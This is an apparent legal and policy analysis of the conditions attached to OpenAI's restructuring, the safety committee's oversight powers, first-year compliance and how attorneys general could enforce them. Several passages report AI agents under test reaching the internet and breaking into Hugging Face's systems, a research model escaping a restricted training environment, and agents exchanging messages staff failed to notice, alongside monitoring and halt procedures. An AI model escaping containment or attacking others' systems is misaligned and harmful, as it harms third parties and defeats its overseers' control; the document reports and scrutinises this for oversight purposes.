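The committee depends on company executives for most of what it knows. Kolter has access to the company's board meetings and papers, its committees' meetings, and anything else the directors receive about AI safety and security. Executives cannot warn the directors about a dangerous model without Kolter having access to the warning, but they could fail to warn the directors or Kolter at all. The *Preparedness Framework* lets the committee demand reports, but this is useful only if its members know what to ask for.

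The committee also depends on the staff who assess the models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Either way, the conditions give the committee no say over who assesses the models or how many people do.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a program, begun in November 2026, that lets four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. These assessors could give the committee a second source of information, especially if they could report to Kolter without going through the executives whose work they were checking.

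### Training runs and internal use

A power to halt releases would not have prevented OpenAI's two most alarming incidents of 2026, because neither involved releasing a model to the public. In July, OpenAI agents under test reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September.

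OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the committee may look only at public launches. The written consent, as quoted in the memorandum, gives the committee oversight of safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Training is part of developing a model, and OpenAI also counts internal use as deployment. The *Preparedness Framework* covers some agents "deployed only internally", and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats "internal deployment" as a stage between research and public release. The OpenAI Foundation also describes the committee as governing safety practices "across all of OpenAI".

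The committee's power to stop a training run is harder to establish. Overseeing "processes and practices" could mean approving general rules for training without a veto over any particular run. The power to require mitigations goes "up to and including" halting a release, so the company's lawyers could argue that the committee can do nothing more drastic than that. Cancelling a large training run might cost more than postponing a launch, so it could fall outside the committee's power under that reading.

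The best argument for the committee relies on its right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, in development as well as deployment. Restarting training after a model has escaped is surely such an action. This seems the better reading, particularly since OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development. But the attorneys general could have made this argument unnecessary by adding "training and internal use" to the sentence about halting releases.

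OpenAI's other main safety policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, leaves the question open. OpenAI wrote it to comply with SB 53 and European rules, and it covers internal use only "in some cases". Its incident section calls for notifying "appropriate internal teams" and does not mention the committee. The committee's stated role is to receive material updates to the framework "for oversight".

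Even with clear authority, the committee's five directors, who have other jobs, could not act quickly enough to stop a model that was misbehaving during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By November, a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

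They could, however, approve the rules for when staff must stop a run, and they could decide whether it may restart, a decision that usually allows more time. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI eventually aims to produce "safety cases", detailed arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. If OpenAI followed its own advice, the committee could review these documents and ask to approve each one before a run continues.

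### Staff and incentives

Not For Private Gain argues that part-time directors need full-time staff and outside experts to effectively oversee a company with thousands of employees. The conditions do not require OpenAI to provide either. Kolter and Christiano know the field well, but reading a safety report closely, rerunning some of its tests and interviewing the people who wrote it could take weeks.

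The Foundation can afford to hire specialists. Twenty of them at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or about 0.015% of the $130 billion its stake was worth at closing.

The Foundation's warrant might also bias the committee toward quick releases, as Not For Private Gain warns. If the warrant's tenfold target has a 15-year deadline, the company's share price would have to rise an average of about 16.6% a year. A delayed release that stopped all growth for the first three months would raise the required rate for the remaining time to about 16.9%.

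The warrant is therefore a weak reason to rush any particular release now. It would be a much stronger reason if the share price were just short of the target with a year to go. The Foundation's ordinary shares probably matter more for now, because if a delay lowers the share price, the Foundation immediately has less money for its charitable work.

In principle, the mission-only rule deals with this problem, since it forbids considering stockholders' financial interests and the Foundation is a stockholder. But a committee member could argue that the Foundation's wealth is part of the mission, because a richer Foundation can do more for humanity. The conditions should have explicitly ruled out that argument, because it could make almost any profitable release count as good for the mission.

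### Who decided to pause in 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns. After the September escape, OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

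OpenAI's two August statements attribute the decisions to "we" and do not mention the safety committee. Company staff receive the monitoring system's alerts, and the *Preparedness Framework* gives the chief executive the final say. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This evidence suggests that management made the August decisions, though it may have consulted the committee first or acted at its urging.

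The public record does not make clear who ordered the September pause or whether the committee approved Astra's release. OpenAI now requires reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before its public release. It is also unclear whether the committee takes part in these reviews or only hears the results.

The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's management will sometimes accept delay and expense for safety, but very little evidence about whether the committee could impose a delay that management opposed. The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release over management's objections. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that the committee and the board had reviewed a safety assessment, but a review can end in approval without anyone using the power to refuse.

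The committee's role may also be changing. OpenAI had expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August, when Astra may already have reached it, the company was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under the existing framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and company leadership makes the final decision. Leadership could therefore reduce the committee's role in everyday decisions without formally changing its authority, and OpenAI might then argue that it did not have to notify Bonta's office in advance.

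## Checking compliance in the first year

OpenAI kept nearly all the conditions that outsiders can easily check. The likely exception is the annual public report, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. But many conditions concern private contracts, meetings and deliberations, and the public knows very little about how OpenAI has carried those out.

The fullest public assessment came from critics of the restructuring. In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments and rated OpenAI compliant on five. It "presumed" compliance on eight more, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. The table starts from that assessment and adds later events.

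| What the conditions required | What OpenAI did by early December 2026 | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both headquarters in California | Stayed in San Francisco | All of it |
| Let the Foundation appoint and remove company directors | The Foundation still held the Class N shares | The legal right, but not how independently the Foundation uses it |
| Give the company the Foundation's mission | Made no known change to either mission | All of it, from the certificates |
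| Publish the OpenAI Charter | Kept it on its website | All of it |
| Make Foundation directors serve the mission, and use its California assets for it | Announced no change | Very little |
| Get the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of change | Made no known change without approval | Only changes that become public |
| Put the mission-only rule for safety in the company's certificate | Did so | The rule, but not directors' reasons for a decision |
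| Give the safety committee an approval right by contract | Has not published the contract | Nothing |
| Keep the committee's chair off the company's board, with access to its meetings | Kept Zico Kolter as chair | His position, but not what he sees |
| Let the committee require safeguards or halt a release | Delayed models at the committee's request, according to Kolter | Only his testimony |
| Continue reducing risks to teenagers and others | Launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 | That the measures exist; experts dispute how well they work |
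| Give the Foundation staff and resources free of charge | Has not said what it provided | Nothing |
| Have a second Foundation-only director within a year | Appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026 | All of it |
| Have a majority of independent company directors | Had only one director from management, Sam Altman | Who works for OpenAI, but not how the board judged other ties |
| Adopt conflict policies and set up three independent committees | Had not confirmed the committees' membership by September | Very little |
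| Publish a report on the mission at least annually | Published none by September, and apparently none since | All of it, once a report exists |
| Be available for regular meetings with the attorneys general | Has not disclosed any details | Nothing |
| Give notice of major changes | Made no known change that required notice | Only changes that become public |
| Train directors who sit on both boards | Has not confirmed the training | Nothing |

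Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the safety committee has some effect. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models he meant or when the delays happened, so some of the delays may have come before the restructuring.

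Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of its safety failures in 2026, including the Hugging Face incident. That rating seems hasty, because the rule requires a provision in the company's certificate, and the certificate contains it. The provision governs decisions by directors and the safety committee, but staff made the known mistakes before the attack. For example, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". To show that directors broke the rule, an attorney general would need evidence that they knew about such a decision and let money influence it.

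### Does a new director satisfy both states?

Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline. He and Kolter give the Foundation the two directors outside the company's board that the Delaware Department of Justice required.

The California Attorney General's memorandum is harder to apply because it requires a "current" Foundation director. If that means a director at the time of signing, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the seven people with seats on both boards should have left the company's board. If it means anyone who is a director when the year ends, he counts.

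The strict reading has decent textual support. Anyone serving on a board is a current director, so the word "current" adds nothing on the looser reading. The memorandum also uses the phrases "as currently codified", about the mission, and "current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and both refer to the situation in October 2025.

The looser reading is still more likely to win. The two states negotiated together and signed nearly identical terms, so it would be odd if only California had meant to force a director off the company's board. A newcomer also serves the apparent purpose at least as well as someone who has just spent a year helping run the company. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new, independent director with relevant expertise, and Christiano fits that description.

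Kolter's role as a non-voting observer on the company's board should not disqualify him under either text. The states required him to stay off that board but gave him the right to attend its meetings, so they evidently did not regard an observer as a director.

Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal protects the government's work from his new conflict of interest, but the center loses his help with evaluating models.

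Before Christiano arrived, OpenAI had increased the overlap between the two boards. On 21 July, the day it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, it announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, were joining both. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on both boards at closing, and nine of eleven did after Christiano's appointment. The conditions allow this because they set a minimum number of Foundation-only directors but don't limit how many directors can sit on both boards. A minimum proportion would have required more Foundation-only directors as the board grew.

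### Directors' outside interests

It is harder to say whether OpenAI's board has an independent majority because Nubank and BNY are both OpenAI customers. After July the board had nine members, so it needed five independent directors. Eight do not work for the company, but Not For Private Gain identified commercial ties for five of them. If such ties disqualified a director, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman would count as independent.

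The memorandum leaves that judgment to the company's board, so counting customers doesn't prove a violation. An attorney general could ask how the board reached its findings. OpenAI has not published the standard it uses.

The evidence in *Musk v. Altman* raised more specific concerns. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which advocates published in October 2026, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras. Altman also had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that was negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity. In all, he held more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that did business with OpenAI.

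These conflicts are large, but they do not by themselves break the conditions, because the memorandum requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and does not ban any particular transaction. Compliance depends on whether the three men disclosed their Cerebras shares, whether they stayed out of the decision, and whether OpenAI paid a fair price. Outsiders would need the board's records to answer the first two questions and an expert on chip prices to answer the third.

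Altman's holdings also do not affect the independent majority, since he is an executive and never counted toward it. D'Angelo's shares in Cerebras are more troublesome because he could count toward the majority and was on the safety committee at closing. Cerebras profits when OpenAI buys more computing power, so a committee member who owns its shares has a personal reason to dislike a long pause in training, although the mission-only rule forbids him to consider that interest.

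The *OpenAI Report Card* calls these dealings a pattern of "self-dealing". In charity law, that term usually means a deal between a charity and one of its insiders, but the Cerebras contract was presumably with the company. An attorney general would have to argue, less directly, that the Foundation's directors neglected their duty by allowing the company to make a bad deal.

Others have asked for an investigation anyway. In May, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition urged Bonta to revisit his agreement because of the trial evidence, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). It also asked him to look into the Cerebras contract, as Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The House Oversight Committee opened its own inquiry, and ten state attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings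 before OpenAI goes public.

### The annual report and the private meetings

The company must publish "fully public reports at least annually" that show progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. The memorandum doesn't give a date, so OpenAI might argue it has until the end of the calendar year. That would be a strained reading of a promise made in October 2025, but a short delay would be a poor reason to go to court.

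The report's content is a bigger problem. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain what OpenAI counts as a safety and security issue, when the safety committee has used its powers, and how executives told the committee about incidents. It also calls for figures on the committee's staff and funding. This information would be useful, but the memorandum doesn't require any of it, so OpenAI could probably comply with a favorable account of how people use ChatGPT.

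EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025. Those rights are presumably the warrant that critics had been unable to value. If so, the warrant was worth almost a fifth as much as the shares. These figures do not show how many further shares the Foundation would receive, and they do not replace the company's report on its mission.

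The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, roughly half a percent of what its stake was then worth. Not For Private Gain compares this unfavorably with the 5% that a private foundation must spend. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only that March, and the conditions set no minimum for spending. Slow giving therefore doesn't breach them, though it is a fair criticism of a charity whose leaders expect AGI soon.

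The meetings with the attorneys general are even harder to assess because nothing about their timing or content is public. If OpenAI and Bonta's office followed the schedule in the memorandum, the Foundation's representatives met with the office twice in the first year and senior company executives met with it four times.

There is a good case for keeping the discussions confidential, because executives might describe an unfixed security flaw and would probably say less if they expected their comments to become public. But either attorney general could publish a list of dates and participants, which would show that the meetings are taking place without exposing any flaws.

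### The October report card

The *OpenAI Report Card* found that OpenAI had met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". That is a reasonable judgment of the boards, although it is harsh to describe an appointment made seven weeks early as "at the last minute". The report card's accusations about safety are less reliable as descriptions of the memorandum.

One charge is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. Gioino reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. But a charity's legal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, which new wording on a tax form does not amend. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, found no public change to the mission after the restructuring.

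The new wording may still show what OpenAI prefers to emphasize. If its lawyers ever argued that safety was no longer part of the mission, Jennings's office could cite its own announcement of the deal, which described the nonprofit's mission as "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology".

The *OpenAI Report Card* also claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to "properly staff and resource" its safety committee. The memorandum contains no such duty. Paragraph 13 obliges the company to supply staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission, but does not mention the committee. If the Foundation never asks for engineers to help the committee, the company does not break its promise by failing to send them.

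The Foundation's directors might be at fault in that case, because their duty of care could require them to get help with work they can't do alone. By September there was no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's whole role. His answer was still strange, because he chairs a board whose committee can halt a release.

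Another charge is that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. The fuller account in the *OpenAI Report Card* spreads these closures over about two years, from the Superalignment team in 2024 to the Preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks. Some of the closures therefore happened before the memorandum existed and could not have violated it.

Sources disagree even on the date of that closure. The *OpenAI Report Card* dates it to right before the Hugging Face incident, but OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, places it afterward. If the team closed afterward, its absence cannot have contributed to the attack. According to OECD, OpenAI reassigned the team's duties to other groups. In any case, the conditions do not require the company to keep a particular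 team.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the *OpenAI Report Card* point by point, but its other statements give some idea of its defense. The Foundation presented Christiano's appointment as building on the commitments to the two states, and called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. It also wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to ask for stronger rules under SB 53, including shutdown controls and independent audits. These statements don't include the number of people who work for the committee, which OpenAI could easily disclose.

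### What limits monitoring

Much of the most useful information from the first year came out because Elon Musk sued OpenAI. Without his lawsuit, the public would not have Kolter's account of the delays or Taylor's description of the Foundation, and would know much less about Altman's investments. The attorneys general may have learned all this earlier in private. But a competitor's lawyers revealed more to the public than required cooperation did in a year, which is not a good sign for public oversight.

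Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that the attorneys general should not rely only on OpenAI's own account of its compliance. Bonta's office can subpoena records, but the information it routinely receives still depends on what executives put on the agenda.

Even honest executives cannot report problems they have not noticed. In November 2026 Bonta sued over the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* recounts OpenAI's claim that it learned of its agents' attack from Hugging Face days later. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents exchanging messages in May but had not understood the significance. An executive who met the state's lawyers in June could have sincerely told them that everything was under control.

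The states also have few people to do this work. Supervising charities is a small part of an attorney general's job, and the lawyers who do it have many other charities to watch. A state that can staff a major lawsuit may not have anyone free to read safety reports every quarter. California's complaint names eight lawyers besides Bonta, but it relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law, and none of the eight signed the memorandum. The Foundation pays for outside experts only when the state is reviewing a major transaction.

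OpenAI's new embedded assessments could help with the shortage of technical staff. The four outside organizations work on site, and the program's rules cover discussions with employees and the publication of findings. Lawyers for Bonta and Jennings could compare the assessors' published findings with what executives tell them. But the conditions do not require OpenAI to continue the program or to give the attorneys general any unpublished findings.

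## Taking a broken condition to court

An attorney general who finds that OpenAI has broken a condition can complain at the next quarterly meeting, but only a judge can force OpenAI to comply. The commitments appear in at least five documents, and who can enforce a commitment depends on which document it is in.

| Document | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California memorandum | The Foundation | California's attorney general |
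| Delaware statement | The Foundation, if it accepted the terms | Delaware's attorney general |
| The company's certificate of incorporation | The company and its directors | The Foundation and other stockholders |
| Contract on the safety committee's approval right | The Foundation and the company | Each against the other |
| Support and Services Agreement | The Foundation and the company | Each against the other |

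The attorneys general can directly enforce only their own agreements. For everything else, they have to go through the Foundation.

### What OpenAI signed in California

The California memorandum works much like a contract. Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI promised to meet the conditions. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. But the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so OpenAI would not automatically owe the state anything if it skipped its annual report.

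Only the attorney general and the Foundation are parties to the memorandum, although the company has to carry out many of the promises, such as publishing the annual report, keeping a majority of independent directors and sending executives to the quarterly meetings. The company could not have signed in its present form, because OpenAI filed the company's certificate of incorporation on 28 October, the day after the date on the memorandum.

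The California Attorney General's text defines "OpenAI" to include the Foundation's subsidiaries. Renny Hwang, a lawyer at one of those subsidiaries, signed on the Foundation's behalf. The state could argue that the business therefore accepted the terms too. OpenAI could answer that paragraph 23 applies the terms only to the parties.

The state can avoid this dispute by suing the Foundation. The Foundation could not plausibly claim that it has no power over the company's annual report, because it can replace every director who refuses to publish one. A judge could order it to use that power. This would take longer than ordering the company directly, and the delay would matter little for a report but a great deal for a dangerous model. Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident names both the Foundation and the company, but it relies on unfair competition and public nuisance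 law rather than the memorandum.

OpenAI might also rely on the memorandum's use of the word "Representations" for the conditions. In contract law, a representation is usually a statement of fact that is true or false when it is made. OpenAI could argue that it only gave an accurate description of the structure it was about to create. That argument would probably fail for most of the conditions, because the list begins with "It is therefore agreed" and conditions such as holding quarterly meetings can only be met over time. It is more likely to succeed for the promise about the Foundation's mission, which refers to the mission "as of the Recapitalization".

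The memorandum excludes all other understandings on the subject, "oral or otherwise", so Bonta could not sue over anything Altman told him privately about expanding in California.

### Did OpenAI sign the Delaware statement?

The public accounts do not establish whether OpenAI signed the Delaware statement. Its title suggests that Jennings issued it on her own authority. The Delaware Department of Justice describes it that way too, and says she "secured" the commitments as a condition of issuing it. The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) calls the outcome both a settlement and an agreement, and Not For Private Gain calls both states' documents memoranda of understanding. None of these sources mentions an OpenAI signature.

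If OpenAI signed, Jennings could sue for breach of contract. If it did not, she could look for other proof that it accepted the terms, such as a letter from its lawyers. She could also argue that she relied on OpenAI's promises when she gave up the chance to challenge the deal before it closed. Courts sometimes enforce a promise for that reason even without a contract, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel.

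The signature matters less because Jennings can also sue the Foundation's directors in the Court of Chancery for breaching their duty to the mission. Directors who promised the state something for the benefit of humanity and then ignored the promise would have trouble showing that they had been loyal to that mission.

### The company's certificate and contracts

The mission-only rule for safety and security issues is in the certificate of incorporation, and stockholders can ordinarily sue directors who violate a certificate. Delaware's 2% ownership threshold applies to lawsuits about how a PBC's directors balance profit against the public benefit. A stockholder who owns less than 2% might argue that the threshold does not apply here, since the mission-only rule leaves directors nothing to balance.

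Few stockholders are likely to make that argument, because they would be suing to have directors give less weight to their own financial interests. The Foundation has a much better reason to sue, and it is also the obvious plaintiff if the company breaks one of their contracts.

If the safety committee refuses to approve a model and the company releases it anyway, the Foundation could go to court the same day and ask for an injunction. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, but having a copy does not give the attorney general a right to enforce it. Outsiders can sometimes enforce a contract if the parties intended to give them that right, but it is unclear whether this contract, which is unpublished, gives them that right.

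If the Foundation did nothing, the state could sue its directors for failing to protect the mission. California could also argue that OpenAI had broken the memorandum, which requires an "effective approval right", because a right that the company can ignore without consequences is not effective.

### What the state would have to prove

A broken promise is the simplest claim to prove. The state would have to show that there was an agreement, that the state kept its side and that OpenAI did not. It would not have to prove bad faith. Such a claim works much better for conditions that a judge can check against a calendar or a list of directors, such as the 21 days' notice before a change of control, than for the vague promise about risks to teenagers.

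The memorandum also contains two very broad promises, that the Foundation's directors will act with loyalty and care to further the mission, and that the board will make the Foundation carry out its charitable purpose. California could therefore argue that a serious breach of fiduciary duty also breaches the agreement, and sue in San Francisco. Delaware law would still determine what loyalty and care require.

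Suing the directors themselves for breach of fiduciary duty is harder, because the state would have to show what they knew, how they reached their decision and whose interests they were serving. It could start by looking at their personal investments. California's self-dealing statute, section 5233 of the Corporations Code, covers a transaction if the charity is a party to it and a director has a material financial interest in it, unless one of three exceptions applies. The Cerebras contract would probably fall outside this statute because it was presumably with the company rather than the charity.

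The state could also claim that OpenAI obtained the state's consent with inaccurate information. Bonta's promise not to object depends on information that OpenAI asserted was "true and accurate in all material respects". An honest but important mistake might be enough to support the claim, because the wording does not require a lie.

A mistake about the price of the restructuring, for example, could matter. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, cites testimony that the 2019 subsidiary's profit cap was "north of $250 billion". The nonprofit was entitled to profits above the cap. If OpenAI had given the states' advisers a much higher figure for the cap, that right would have looked less valuable than it was, and a 26% stake would have looked like a better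 exchange for it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this.

Fraud would require the state to prove more. Under California law, it would have to show that OpenAI made a statement it knew was false, intending the state to rely on it, and that the state reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. A promise can be fraudulent if the person making it never meant to keep it.

Musk's lawsuit produced the kind of evidence that helps. In late 2017 OpenAI's leaders assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit. In private notes from that November, Greg Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say this, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could interpret the notes as showing an intent to deceive. An attorney general would need something comparable from October 2025, such as an executive's message saying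 that the safety committee would never be allowed to delay an important product.

Winning on this point would release California from its promise not to object, but the state would still have to prove separately that the restructuring was unlawful.

### What a judge could order

An order to perform is the most realistic remedy. A judge could order the Foundation to have the annual report published by a certain date, to give the notice it failed to give, or to train its directors. Anyone who disobeyed would risk being held in contempt. Damages would be a poor substitute because a court could not sensibly assign a dollar value to a missing report.

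To block an imminent model release, the state would need a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until trial. Federal judges ask whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. California courts weigh similar questions.

Musk asked for such an order to stop OpenAI's conversion. The same court's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) refused it, mainly because Musk had not shown he was likely to win. But Gonzalez Rogers agreed with him about the harm, writing that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm". An attorney general with a signed agreement would start from a better position than Musk, who had only emails, but would still need to produce evidence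 of a breach within days.

Removing a director is more drastic. Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law lets the Court of Chancery remove a director who has been convicted of a felony or found in court to have breached the duty of loyalty, if removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. Only the corporation or someone suing on its behalf can request this, so Jennings might have to rely on the court's more general powers over charities. Removal would also accomplish little if the remaining Foundation directors chose a like-minded replacement.

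Unwinding the restructuring is the least likely remedy, because investors have relied on the new structure. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Each new group of stockholders makes it harder to restore the old structure without hurting people who did nothing wrong. A judge would more likely leave the company in place and order changes to how the Foundation supervises it.

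### A risky release

Suppose OpenAI's staff report that a new model could help ordinary criminals break into hospitals' computer systems, and they recommend two more months of work on the safeguards. A competitor is about to launch a similar model, and the safety committee votes three to two to release OpenAI's model immediately. An attorney general suspects the majority wanted to protect the company's revenue.

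The state would first have to find out about the vote. The conditions don't require OpenAI to tell the attorneys general about releases, so the state would probably learn of it from an employee, one of the two dissenting members or the press. It could then demand the staff's reports and earlier drafts, the committee's minutes, its members' messages to executives, and any sales forecasts the members received. It would also want a list of the members' investments.

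Courts defer to directors under the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the result. A judge would therefore not decide whether two more months of testing were worthwhile. The state would have to show that something was wrong with how or why the committee decided as it did, and the strength of the state's case would depend on the records.

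| What the records show | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Members studied the reports and explained why a quick release served the mission | OpenAI wins, even if criminals later misuse the model |
| Members approved the release without reading the reports | The state has a good case that they breached their duty of care |
| A member in the majority owned stock in a business that profits from the release | The judge examines the decision much more closely |
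| Members wrote that they could not afford to lose sales to the competitor | The state has a strong case, because they considered something the rule forbids |

A message about losing sales would help the directors of an ordinary company, since it would show that they were thinking about the business, but under the mission-only rule it is evidence against them. This is probably the rule's greatest practical value in court, because a judge can apply it without knowing anything about AI.

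The directors' best defense would be OpenAI's old argument that it needs commercial success to influence how others develop AI. Accepting this argument would greatly weaken the rule, but a judge might still hesitate to call the directors disloyal if they sincerely believed it. The argument would be much more convincing if they had written it down before the vote than if their lawyers came up with it afterward.

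Mixed motives would be difficult too. If one member of the majority was worried about revenue and the other two were not, OpenAI could argue that the bad motive made no difference. But without that member's vote, the committee would have split two to two and might not have approved the release. The result could depend on the committee's unpublished voting rules.

The directors would probably not have to pay damages for carelessness, because Delaware lets a corporation's certificate protect them from such claims, though not from claims of disloyalty or bad faith. An order about the model would be more useful to an attorney general than the directors' money. The judge could block the release until the committee had voted again, considering only the mission, perhaps without any member who had a conflict of interest.

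If the model was already out, the judge could order OpenAI to restrict or withdraw it, which is possible when the model runs on OpenAI's own servers but not when people have already downloaded its weights. The state would also usually be late. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming its Critical rating, which is barely enough time to draft a request for an injunction, let alone gather evidence for one. Such a lawsuit would do more to make the committee careful about its next decision than to stop the one in dispute.

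### Who else can sue

California lets a few other people sue over self-dealing at a charity, including its current directors and officers and anyone the attorney general grants "relator" status, which lets a private person bring a case under the attorney general's authority. All of them must include the attorney general in the lawsuit.

Current directors are the most promising plaintiffs because they can see the evidence. *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), which explained why attorneys general supervise charities, also let a minority of a charity's trustees sue their colleagues. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who don't sit on the company's board, could bring a similar suit if the rest of the Foundation's board ignored a serious breach.

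Directors would have to sue before they left the board. Musk had resigned as a director in 2018, and Shivon Zilis joined his lawsuit after leaving the board in 2023. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed their self-dealing claim because neither had a current position at OpenAI. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that a director who has already sued can continue the case after losing their seat, so a board cannot end the lawsuit just by removing that director.

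Relator status is at the attorney general's discretion. Musk and Zilis asked for it, and their complaint named Bonta as a defendant because he had not responded to their efforts to make him a plaintiff. After Bonta's office declined to join the case, Musk asked it to reconsider. The office replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" and that it was answering only "as a courtesy", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

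Donors can sometimes sue without the attorney general's permission. In one California case, a donor paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, but the university did not appoint a qualified surgeon. An appeals court let the donor sue. Gonzalez Rogers relied on this case when she allowed Musk to sue over the roughly $38 million he had given OpenAI.

OpenAI objected that much of Musk's money had gone through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at another charity, from which a donor recommends grants after giving up legal ownership of the money. The judge held that Musk did not lose his right to sue by using an intermediary. Such funds are very common, so the opposite ruling would have left many large donors unable to enforce the terms of their gifts.

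A donor's right is still much narrower than an attorney general's. Musk could try to enforce the terms of his own gifts, the last of which he made in 2020, but not the conditions that two states negotiated five years later. The Foundation now has so much stock that it hardly needs new donors, so it can avoid giving anyone else this right.

The general public cannot sue to enforce the conditions. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law interviewed in *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*, suggested that a judge who thought an attorney general was failing to act for political reasons could appoint a "special interest party" to represent the public. But this would help only if someone had already brought a case.

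### What happened to Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in August 2024, and by November his complaint contained 26 claims. He wanted the court to remove Altman and reverse OpenAI's conversion. The Decoder (2026) valued the lawsuit at $134 billion.

The main dispute was whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use the money for a particular purpose. Musk said he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. No contract or gift agreement recorded these conditions. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called the question a "toss-up", and in January 2026 she decided it needed a trial.

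OpenAI had meanwhile tried to use its agreements with the states against Musk, arguing that he was trying to "usurp" the authority of the two attorneys general (Swift, 2025). In her January order, Gonzalez Rogers quoted the statement in *Holt* that there is no rule against "supplementing the Attorney General's power". The agreements did not prevent the trial, so OpenAI's investors had to wait for its result even though both states had already promised not to object.

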